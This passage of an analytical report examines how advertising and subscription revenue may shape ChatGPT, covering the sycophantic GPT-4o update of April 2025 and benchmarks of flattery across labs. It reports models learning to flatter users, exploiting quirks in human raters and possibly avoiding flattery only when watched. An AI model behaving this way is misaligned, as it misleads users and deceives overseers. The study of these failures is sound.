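If OpenAI's description is accurate, this design prevents the crudest kind of influence. A shoe company can't pay to have its shoes recommended in the answer, because the model writing the answer never receives the ad.

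The design does not control how OpenAI trains that model or chooses between versions of it. For example, an A/B test might compare two versions that users like equally well, one of which tends to end its answers by offering to compare products and leads to more clicks on ads. If managers chose that version because of the clicks, advertising would have changed ChatGPT's answers even though the two systems exchanged no data. The January rules forbid this too, but compliance in this case depends on managers' decisions.

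Asad Awan, OpenAI's head of monetization, has said that user trust comes first in advertising decisions, followed by value to users, value to advertisers and then revenue, according to Communicate Online's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust*. The NYU Stern center wanted stronger protection, including separate teams for ads and answers.

The privacy promise also has a gap. OpenAI gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but advertisers can add a tracking code to an ad's link. If a company aims one ad at conversations about changing jobs, it can guess what someone who arrives through that link was discussing. OpenAI says it has guardrails against narrow targeting, which should make such guesses less revealing.

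In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks on an ad start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business (*Reimagining advertising with AI*). This doesn't break OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT's own answers, since the user has chosen to talk to a sponsor. In August OpenAI also said it would explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. The promise will cover less of the product if more of what people read there comes from sponsors.

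### Anthropic's case against ads

On February 4, five days before the first ads appeared in ChatGPT, Anthropic published *Claude is a space to think*, in which it promised to keep Claude free of advertising. The post gives the example of someone who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant with no ads would look into possible causes, such as stress or habits, while one funded by ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell.

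That example matters less for ChatGPT if its answers really are independent of the ads. Anthropic's stronger argument is that even separate ads would reward a company for increasing how long and how often people use an assistant, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic also expects this incentive to grow once a company builds advertising into its revenue targets. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, similarly argues that advertisers become a second customer whose needs compete with those of users.

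OpenAI's incentive to prolong conversations depends on how advertisers pay and whether there are more ads to sell. Payment per click weakens that incentive. OpenAI also had more ad space than it could fill by itself, and in November it signed deals with two advertising technology companies to fill the rest, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. While ad space goes unsold, longer conversations mostly add computing costs.

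Even at the Cyber Monday run rate, OpenAI would earn less than $3 a year from each of its roughly 1.1 billion non-paying users, below the estimated $5 it costs to serve each of them. Anthropic's argument therefore fits OpenAI's finances in 2026 less well than its plans for 2030, when the company expects to earn far more from each free user.

Anthropic says it may revisit the policy and promises to explain its reasons if it does. It accepts that ads users choose to see might avoid some of these problems. It also wants Claude to help people shop, as long as the user starts the search. Anthropic is still subject to the incentive it describes, because it sells subscriptions.

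### The Super Bowl campaign and OpenAI's reply

On February 8, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials that showed AI assistants interrupting personal advice with sales pitches. Altman called Anthropic "dishonest" and accused it of making an expensive product for "rich people", according to AIChief.

His criticism of the commercial's accuracy had merit, because OpenAI had ruled out this kind of ad three weeks earlier, and the ads it launched the next day appeared below ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic's written argument against ads kept separate from answers was fairer to OpenAI, but it would have been much harder to show in a short commercial.

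Altman also replied that ads pay for access. He wrote that more people in Texas used ChatGPT for free than used Claude in the whole United States. Friar had made a similar case at Davos in January, saying that OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026)). The argument is serious because most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. But ChatGPT was free for more than three years before it had ads, while investors and subscribers covered the cost. Without ads, free users would more likely face tighter limits than lose access.

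Altman's comparison with Texas also supports the criticism that Anthropic gave up very little revenue by refusing ads. If Claude had 100 million free users and each brought in $3 a year, ads would earn $300 million a year, less than 0.4 percent of Anthropic's run rate in October. The refusal may even have helped sales by giving the company something to advertise and reassuring businesses that share confidential work with Claude.

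Anthropic's refusal to run ads is what one would expect if its founders dislike advertising, but also if the company has little to gain from it. The policy would be better evidence of the founders' beliefs if Anthropic kept it after consumers became a large part of its business.

### Who gains when ads pay for part of the service

The argument about free access depends on advertising money improving the service free users get. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models when this would happen for an AI company with no rivals. The company offers plans that differ in price, quality (such as a better model or higher limits) and amount of advertising.

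People differ in how much they value quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the company can't tell how much any given person values it. If it makes a cheap plan too good, people who would have paid more will choose it. The company therefore has a reason to limit the quality of cheap plans.

If a plan has quality *q* and ad intensity *a*, between 0 and 1, the model makes three assumptions:

- Ads make the service less useful, so the user gets only *q*(1 − *δa*). People may trust the answers less, for example, or share less information.
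- Ads earn *λqa* + *r*(*a* − *a*²/2). The first part grows with quality, because a model that understands people better can match ads better. The second part does not depend on quality.
- Quality costs the company *q*²/2 per user, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

In the model, if the company sells only subscriptions, the half of people who value quality least get no useful service. The table shows what happens when the company also runs ads, with values from one of the paper's examples (*δ* = 0.6, *λ* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.15).

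| People ranked by how much they value quality | What they get with ads | Compared with subscriptions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | Ads but no useful service | No change |
| 25% to 67% | Useful service with the most ads | Better off |
| 67% to 85% | Better service with fewer ads | Worse off |
| Top 15% | The same ad-free service as before | Worse off |

For someone 60 percent of the way up this ranking, the company raises the plan's quality from 0.20 to 0.28, but ads reduce its useful quality to about 0.11. The plan is less useful to this person than before, but they are better off because its price falls by more than half, from 0.11 to about 0.05.

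Ads can affect ChatGPT subscribers who never see one. People on the ad-free plans pay about 5 to 8 percent more for an unchanged service because ads have made the plans just below theirs worse, which gives subscribers less reason to switch down.

The effect on the free tier depends mostly on *λ*, the extra advertising income from better quality. If *λ* were zero, the company would show ads to the lower half and still give them nothing useful. Advertising improves a free service only if the company earns more from ads when the service gets better. Payment per click may give OpenAI a reason to improve its free tier, since a model that understands what someone needs can find an ad that person is more likely to click.

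A limit on ads can help users in this model, but only under some conditions. In another of the paper's examples, consumers' total benefit is 0.032 with no limit, 0.042 with a complete ban and 0.049 with a cap at 78 percent of the maximum. The cap makes the service more useful but leaves enough income to pay for quality. In the table's example, however, a slight limit would make consumers as a group worse off because some would lose useful service.

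The model's main weakness as a description of ChatGPT is that it leaves out competitors and future periods. It predicts that many people would get nothing useful without ads, yet OpenAI gave them a useful free service without ads for years. The model by Zhang and colleagues, which includes competitors and future subscriptions, helps explain why good service can be profitable even without ads. Ji and colleagues' model is more useful for showing how a change to one plan affects the others.

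Experiments support the concern that offering a plan with ads can lead paying subscribers to downgrade. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla (2026), in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms*, ran four experiments with 1,063 participants in total, measuring intentions rather than actual purchases. When they added one plan with ads between a limited free plan and a premium one, free users moved up to it, but paying subscribers moved down. With two such plans, free users still moved up and subscribers were more likely to stay. OpenAI's free and Go tiers, both with ads, resemble the two-plan design.

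### Have the rules held?

None of the evidence so far shows OpenAI breaking its rules, but little of it could reveal a violation. On March 26, OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users dismissed few ads. In August, it said that its measures of trust and relevance remained strong. OpenAI gave no figures in either statement and did not explain how it measured trust.

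Even with better figures, stable trust scores would be poor evidence that a chatbot's answers are independent, because people may trust answers that favor an advertiser. Ji and colleagues cite two relevant studies. Tang and others found in 2025 that users can miss sponsored recommendations inside a chatbot's reply even when it discloses them. In a 2026 experiment, Qin and others found that an advertising label on a product users had asked for reduced their trust, because the AI seemed less neutral. The two studies suggest that a company could lose more trust by labeling ads clearly than by hiding them in answers.

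OpenAI's promise to keep chats from advertisers may not fully reassure people. In a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants by Zappi, a market research company, 27 percent said they would be less willing to use personalization if the assistants showed ads.

Kaiser and Schulze found that unpaid referrals to shops dropped after ads arrived, which is some evidence of what users do. Some people may have clicked on an ad instead of a link in the answer. If so, advertising changed where people shopped without changing ChatGPT's answers.

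Because OpenAI introduced ads in different countries at different times, researchers could also test their influence more directly by asking ChatGPT the same questions in each country before and after ads started. If ChatGPT began to recommend advertisers more often only in countries with ads, that would be evidence that the ads influenced its answers. The test would not detect a general shift toward shopping advice if OpenAI made that change everywhere at once.

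To detect that kind of change, someone would need to see which measurements OpenAI used to choose between versions of the model. In January, the NYU Stern center called for independent audits, pointing out that users can't check for biased answers themselves. Most of what the public knows about how OpenAI separates ads from answers still comes from the company.

Senator Edward Markey questioned seven large AI companies about their advertising safeguards in 2026 and introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors. OpenAI already tries to keep ads away from minors, so the bill would make that voluntary rule law. The ban would not cover OpenAI's promises to adults that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it will not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT.

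## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the use of engagement signals

OpenAI had trouble with engagement signals before it sold ads. In late April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the app earned its money from subscriptions.

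OpenAI explained the episode twice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short notice, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, explained in much more detail how the company trains and tests its updates.

### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI updates ChatGPT models through post-training, which shapes how a model answers after it has learned from a large body of text. The model first learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, OpenAI rates them using a set of reward signals, and training makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

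The reward signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public guide to how its models should behave. The trained model's behavior depends on both the signals and the weight OpenAI gives each one.

The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also found that in some cases a user's stored memories made flattery worse. OpenAI did not disclose how it weighted the reward signals, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed to the sycophancy.

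### How approval turns into flattery

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about a weak business plan. An honest answer points out that the costs are too high, while a flattering one praises the idea. The main reward signal scores the honest answer 0.8 out of 1 and the flattering answer 0.6. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, converted to the same scale, give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering answer 0.9. The table shows the weighted average of the two scores for each answer as the weight on user ratings increases.

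| Weight of user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher once approval counts for more than a third of the total. If approval starts at 20 percent and two teams each add ten points to its weight, either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, but both together put the flattering answer ahead. The numbers are invented, but they show how changes that pass their tests individually can fail in combination, as OpenAI believes happened here.

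The model in this example can learn to flatter even though nobody wants it to. Training makes higher-scoring answers more likely, so if praise raises the score on many different questions, the model learns to praise in general. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says sycophantic models may "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" instead of giving better answers. Here, the quirk is that people rate an answer soon after reading it, and someone whose business fails a year later is unlikely to go back and give the praise a thumbs-down.

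OpenAI had been training on another kind of feedback for longer. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), cites people who worked on the training as saying that the app ran these comparisons millions of times a day and that GPT-4o learned from the results. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization." *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a passage in which one of them described it as training a model to copy users' preferences and then maximizing the score.

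Training a model to maximize a score can turn a slight preference among users into a strong habit in the model. If users pick the more flattering of two answers 55 times out of 100, flattery earns a slightly higher score on average. A model trained hard enough on that score will flatter much more than 55 percent of the time, because training rewards higher scores rather than matching users' 55–45 split.

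According to the Journal's sources, early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. Yet they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. Some staff warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates.

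### Why the update shipped

Before the April release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, safety checks and an A/B test with a small number of users. The results generally looked good. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and users appeared to like the new model. Some expert testers, however, said its behavior felt slightly off. Because its launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favorable results. It decided to release the update, which it later described as "the wrong call."

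Employees gave a more pointed account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff. Four employees said that one candidate version, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B testing because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH went too far in prolonging conversations and validating users.

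OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, because some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. These accounts are hard to reconcile, though both could be true if the team discussed the problem without formally objecting. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its account suggests.

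Judging a model by feel is difficult, as Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, noted in discussing the update. Staff may sense that something is wrong but struggle to identify it, and sometimes they will be mistaken. A company with hundreds of millions of users has good reason to want numbers as well. But OpenAI's A/B test, like its new reward signal, measured whether people liked the answers, so a model that had learned to please them was bound to do well. The testers' assessments were the only check based on a different standard.

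Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, before Claude was on sale to the public. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made that research part of its launch process. After rolling back the update, it added sycophancy tests and committed to blocking releases over behavior problems even when A/B tests looked good.

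### A quick rollback to an imperfect model

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. On Sunday night, in response to complaints and internal data, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Fortune (2025) printed the two prompts as posted by Pliny, a pseudonymous user. The old one told the model to "match the user's vibe," and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, doubted that instructions could solve the problem. He warned that a lab might instead teach a model to avoid flattery only when people would notice it.

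The restored version, from March, gives some support to that concern. OpenAI described its answers as more balanced, but Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the March version was one of them. The company kept it because it was better at math, science and coding than earlier versions, and it remained the default for months. The thumbs signal added in April therefore can't explain all of GPT-4o's sycophancy. Users quickly noticed and mocked the extreme flattery in HH, but the milder flattery in the March version did not provoke the same backlash.

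### Engagement goals after the rollback

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told the Times that usage figures had become more important at OpenAI. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to count how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley recalled that this was controversial because researchers were used to judging their work by how impressive a demonstration was. By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

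In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on August 4, 2025, OpenAI said it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also acknowledged tracking whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. OpenAI expected people the app helped to subscribe "for the long haul."

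A company that charges a flat subscription benefits when users return, so it could sincerely stop trying to maximize time spent and still have a strong incentive to train a model that people feel drawn back to.

Two months after the August statement, Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. They told the Times that he wrote that OpenAI faced unprecedented competitive pressure and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

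The goal was modest for a product whose weekly users had grown by 60 percent, from 500 million to 800 million, between April and October. Such a low target suggests that growth had slowed or that managers expected it to slow. It does not show that OpenAI planned to use flattery, because other improvements would also bring people back, such as the faster and more reliable ChatGPT that Simo wanted.

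Altman's "code red" memo in December is more directly relevant to training. As quoted by Schechner and colleagues, he called for "better use of user signals" and gave topping LM Arena as an example. He also wanted more personalization, although OpenAI had found in May that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. According to the article, Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on user signals and could now benefit from it. A person who had worked on GPT-4o recalled that these signals had produced a "wow" increase in daily users.

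OpenAI disputed that it was putting engagement ahead of safety. Its spokeswoman Hannah Wong told the Times that the company aimed for "healthy engagement" and watched whether users returned as a sign of usefulness. Another spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI balanced user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. The company also said it had adjusted its training so that feedback would not have too much influence. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, described the code red to Fortune (2025) as a way to focus on faster improvement in chosen areas. In these replies, OpenAI did not disclose how much weight it gave user feedback in training, so outsiders could not check whether the adjustment was large enough.

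In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) cited the Wall Street Journal as reporting that subscriber defections were still a challenge for OpenAI. OpenAI dismissed the Journal's report as "prime clickbait", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*. If the report was right, the pressure behind the 5 percent goal continued well into 2026.

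### Why GPT-4o came back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable." Some users found the new model colder and felt they had lost a friend. Days later, Altman restored GPT-4o for paying users and said OpenAI would watch how many of them used it. He wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

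The protests continued under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of emotional attachment in about 27 percent and of practical dependence, such as a workflow built around the model, in 13 percent. About 6 percent showed both. A larger study of roughly 57,400 posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), found that complaints about OpenAI's response and trustworthiness were as common as descriptions of personal experience with GPT-4o, at about 15 percent each. Another 10 percent concerned user rights and the governance of AI. People who post under a campaign's hashtag are not typical subscribers, but these figures suggest that many of them objected to OpenAI removing the model, whether or not they thought of it as a companion.

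Some of the attachment may have come from the training. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who warned that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its removal. If so, user feedback is a poor guide to whether a lab should retire such a model, because the users it affects most will be the most determined to keep it. Their reports of benefit still deserve some weight, and one user told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt.

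In October 2025, Altman acknowledged that GPT-4o was harming some users, but promised that paying adults could keep it for now. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13. It publicly explained that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone. People briefed on the decision gave the Journal another reason, according to the text published by To Vima. They said officials had stated in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain and that they preferred to move users to safer alternatives.

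OpenAI's percentage is hard to convert into a number of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users, while the Journal suggests hundreds of thousands. If the percentage applies to all weekly users, of whom there are more than 900 million, the number is above 900,000. At $20 a month, 100,000 subscribers would pay $24 million a year. 900,000 would pay $216 million, which is about 1 percent of OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2025. OpenAI could afford to lose that revenue by then, but in August it had known much less about how many subscribers might leave.

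Paying users thus delayed the removal of a model with known safety problems by about six months. But safety was only one issue in the August dispute. OpenAI had also removed the model menu and disrupted people's work with little notice, so its reversal was partly an ordinary response to annoyed customers. OpenAI limited the number of people exposed to GPT-4o by not restoring it as the default for everyone. The subscription requirement is the clearest sign of commercial influence, because paying $20 a month does not make a user less vulnerable to flattery.

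Concern about harm helped end GPT-4o's availability in ChatGPT, but OpenAI did not stop selling the model to businesses at the same time. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirmed that developers could keep using it through the API after February, and some of its admirers used the API to help build replacements. OpenAI may have expected developers to take responsibility for their own users, or it may have wanted to avoid breaking their products.

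### What each lab may learn from its users

A lab's contracts determine which conversations it can use for training. The table shows the three labs' general rules as of late 2025.

| Lab | Consumer chats | Business and API traffic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on them unless the user opts out | No training by default, though customers can opt in |
| Anthropic | May train on them if the user's setting allows it | No training by default under commercial terms |
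| Google | May use Gemini app chats while the activity setting is on | No training on Workspace data without permission or on paid API traffic, but free API traffic may be used |

Anthropic was the last of the three to make ordinary consumer chats a regular source of training data. Before August 2025 it generally did not train on them unless people sent feedback or its safety systems flagged a conversation. On August 28 it announced that Free, Pro and Max users would have to choose whether to allow training on new and resumed chats. The switch in the notice was already set to allow it, so people who clicked through without reading gave permission. The change also covered Claude Code sessions on these plans, including the $20 subscription, but not the same work done by companies that paid by the token.

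An enterprise-led lab thus has less access to its best customers' conversations. It can compensate by hiring experts, creating tasks with checkable answers and studying how its own staff use the models. Anthropic's change suggests that these substitutes weren't enough. The company said it wanted the data partly to improve coding and reasoning and partly to detect misuse, and neither purpose requires a model to please people.

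A lab that has permission to train on chats does not have to reward its model for user approval. It could use the conversations to find out which questions the model gets wrong and ignore the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A user who opts out of training can still influence a model by rating a response, because OpenAI may use the whole conversation attached to the feedback. Even a lab that never trains on a customer's text can run A/B tests, count how often people return, and release the version that brings the most people back. Privacy settings give users little protection against this use of engagement signals.

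### How much blame belongs to the consumer business

The April update is unusually strong evidence that training on user approval can make a model worse, because OpenAI named the feedback signal as a likely contributor and employees described the same basic problem. The evidence that revenue motivated the update is more indirect. No public account describes anyone choosing HH because it would sell more subscriptions. Employees said HH did better on a measure of users returning daily, which matters to a subscription business but also appeals to a team that wants people to like its work.

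ChatGPT did not carry ads until ten months after the update, so advertising was not the cause. Selling flat-rate subscriptions, as Anthropic also does, was enough to make users' return visits valuable to OpenAI.

Usage-based sales also give a lab reason to please its users. A programmer may give a good rating to an agent that says it has fixed a bug, then find out days later that it hasn't. An agent that agrees with a bad design will also be pleasant to work with, and will use many billable tokens building it. Automated tests catch some of these errors, but they cover only what someone thought to test, and many office tasks have no equivalent.

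OpenAI had faced this problem years earlier in its API business. In 2020 it sold model access to Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and some users became distressed when the app began charging for erotic messages. Employees argued over whether to allow this use. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its models for adult content. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI at the time, told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." OpenAI was then earning little from any customer, so giving one up was easier than it would be for a company whose investors expect rapid growth.

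The consumer business clearly increased both the amount of feedback OpenAI received and the harm a mistake could do, because one default personality reached hundreds of millions of people, including some who were unwell. The volume of feedback made it easy to reward the model for winning users' approval, but OpenAI could have given that feedback less weight or delayed the launch when its testers had doubts.

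Internal records could show how far revenue influenced those decisions. In June 2026, a group of state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on user engagement and retention, among other subjects, according to the Miami Herald's *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*. The most useful documents would be those that managers saw before April 25, 2025, especially any that connected the higher rate at which users returned to HH each day with subscriptions.

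## Tests of flattery and user retention across labs' models

If OpenAI's consumer business pushed GPT-4o toward flattery, OpenAI's models should agree with users and invite them to keep chatting more often than the models of Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses. Google pursues both strategies, so it is unclear how its models should compare.

A Claude model that flatters as much as an OpenAI model of the same age would count against this idea. So would a lab whose models change sharply while its revenue stays much the same. In any case, no lab should score near zero, because all of them train on human preferences, which Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* identifies as a general cause of flattery.

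### The first comparisons

An early test seemed to support the prediction. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, with 660 prompts designed to provoke manipulative behavior. Three AI models graded the answers. One category, user retention, covered attempts to befriend the user, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. Anthropic's four models did this in 64 percent of answers on average, OpenAI's four in 80 percent and Google's three in 84 percent. The averages for sycophancy were 3 percent for Anthropic, 15 percent for OpenAI and 12 percent for Google.

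But models from the same lab differed widely. The retention rate was 41 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 84 percent for Claude 3 Opus, the same as for GPT-4o. Mistral 7B, a small model that its developer gave away, reached 93 percent. A company gains little when users become attached to a free model they run on their own computers, so that result is more likely due to training than to the pursuit of revenue. Kran and colleagues suggest that the differences between labs may reflect their values and attitudes to safety.

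*ELEPHANT* (2025), a test by Myra Cheng and colleagues, compared eight models with human advice-givers. The models offered emotional validation in 76 percent of cases, compared with about 20 percent for people. The test also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. When readers had blamed the poster, the models still approved of the poster's behavior 42 percent of the time on average, ranging from 18 to 65 percent.

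In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model tested except OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 both tended to agree with users who seemed delusional, especially in long conversations.

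### Three tests of 2026 models

These older models are now mostly of historical interest. Three tests from 2026 include much newer ones, and each measures something different.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for nine unwanted behaviors, including flattery, deferring to a user who is wrong, and "engagement hooks", meaning anything that prolongs a conversation beyond what the user asked for. The 969 test messages were based on ones that real people had sent to ChatGPT. Of these, 322 were unchanged, and AI models rewrote the rest to make bad behavior more likely.

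*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models for 809 good and bad behaviors. An AI model played the user in 48,540 conversations of up to six turns. The harmful psychological behaviors include excessive praise and encouraging dependence, but also doing a student's work.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model holds its position under pressure. Another AI model plays someone who is sure of a false claim, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and argues for it for up to 25 turns. The model under test fails if it states the claim as its own view.

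The table shows how often each lab's model failed. Where a test included several models from a lab, the table shows the newest or best-performing one.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: nine unwanted behaviors | 19% (GPT-6 Astra) | 29% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 33% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues: harmful psychological behaviors | 41% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 45% (Claude Sonnet 5) | 59% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |
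| Tang and colleagues: giving in to a false claim | 65% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 74% (Claude Sonnet 5) | 97% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

OpenAI's model did better than Anthropic's in all three tests, the opposite of what the revenue argument predicts. Its lead was small in the second test and shrank during the third. After five turns of the third test, GPT-5.6 Terra had given in on 25 percent of the false claims and Claude Sonnet 5 on 42 percent, but by turn 25 the gap had fallen from 17 points to 9. Google's rates may be high partly because two of the tests used its smaller Flash models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also tested, is not a small model.

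The ranking changes for some behaviors. Claude Opus 5.5 deferred to mistaken users less than any of the other 25 models Huang and colleagues tested, while xAI's Grok 4.7 had the lowest rates of flattery and engagement hooks. In the second test, Claude Sonnet 5 showed behaviors that encourage emotional dependence least often, but still did so in 40 percent of the relevant conversations. Yet in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), all four Claude models were among the quickest of 17 chatbots to stop recommending outside help after a suicidal user refused it.

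Models invited the user to continue in all but one of the 60 conversations that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues designed to test for this, a pass rate of 1.7 percent. Twelve of the 60 were with Claude models, so at least 11 of those contained such an invitation. An offer to do more can be useful, particularly at the end of a piece of work, and a lab that charges by the token also gains when the user accepts. This behavior is therefore a poor way to tell a consumer-led lab from an enterprise-led one.

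Tang and colleagues also examined models' written reasoning where it was available. In 50 to 89 percent of the analyzed turns where a model gave in, its reasoning still contained the correct position, so the model had not simply forgotten the answer or been persuaded. A lab could therefore make its models more accurate by training them to state the correct position already in their reasoning, even if users like the result less.

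### The app and the API

These three tests sent requests directly to the models, with little or no system prompt, rather than through the labs' consumer apps. This is closer to what a developer buys. ChatGPT and the Claude app add their own instructions, and may also add memory or choose between models. A test that leaves all this out could miss the effect of a consumer business entirely.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested both versions in April and May 2026. They gave four models the Reddit conflicts from *ELEPHANT* and checked whether the models validated the user's feelings, softened criticism, accepted the user's framing of the conflict, or took the user's side whichever side that was.

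To measure the last behavior, they told each story twice, once from each side. In one version, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the other, the mother describes the same evening. A model that tells both of them they did nothing wrong is flattering at least one. This measure needs no AI judge, since the model has to answer with a fixed verdict.

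| Model | All four behaviors, API | All four behaviors, app | Clears both sides, API | Clears both sides, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 64% | 82% | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 64% | 22% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 57% | 11% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68% | 61% | 82% | 43% |

The best evidence for the prediction is that the ChatGPT app flattered users more than the other three apps did, and that all three American labs' apps flattered users more than the same models did through the API. Comparing a lab's app with its API is especially useful because the founders, the staff and most of the training are the same for both.

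However, the combined rate rose by 18 percentage points in both the ChatGPT and Claude apps. Subscriptions of all kinds supply only about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, so the increase should have been smaller for Claude if a lab's overall revenue mix determined how much its app flatters. It seems more likely that any company makes its app warmer because individuals will talk to it, which may be a commercial decision even at an enterprise-led lab. Klem and Peters suspect that instructions asking for warmth caused the increase, but their experiment can't identify the cause.

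ChatGPT-5.3 also flattered more than Claude through the API, which conflicts with the results for newer OpenAI models. GPT-5.3 was ChatGPT's default model when this experiment began, and OpenAI may train its mass-market model to be more agreeable than the ones it sells mainly for work. The tests also define flattery differently. Klem and Peters note that Gemini was the most sycophantic model in an earlier test of factual agreement but the least sycophantic in *ELEPHANT*, which measures how a model treats the user's self-image.

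Researchers also can't correct API results by adding a fixed amount for the app, because the difference between the two varies by model. DeepSeek's app was far less likely than its API to clear both sides of blame. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with a simulated user who held conspiratorial or delusional beliefs. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in ChatGPT. GPT-5 showed more in ChatGPT, but the difference was smaller. When the researchers tested the same API model again two months later, its behavior had reversed, so even a careful comparison may soon be out of date.

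### AI judges and a sample of three

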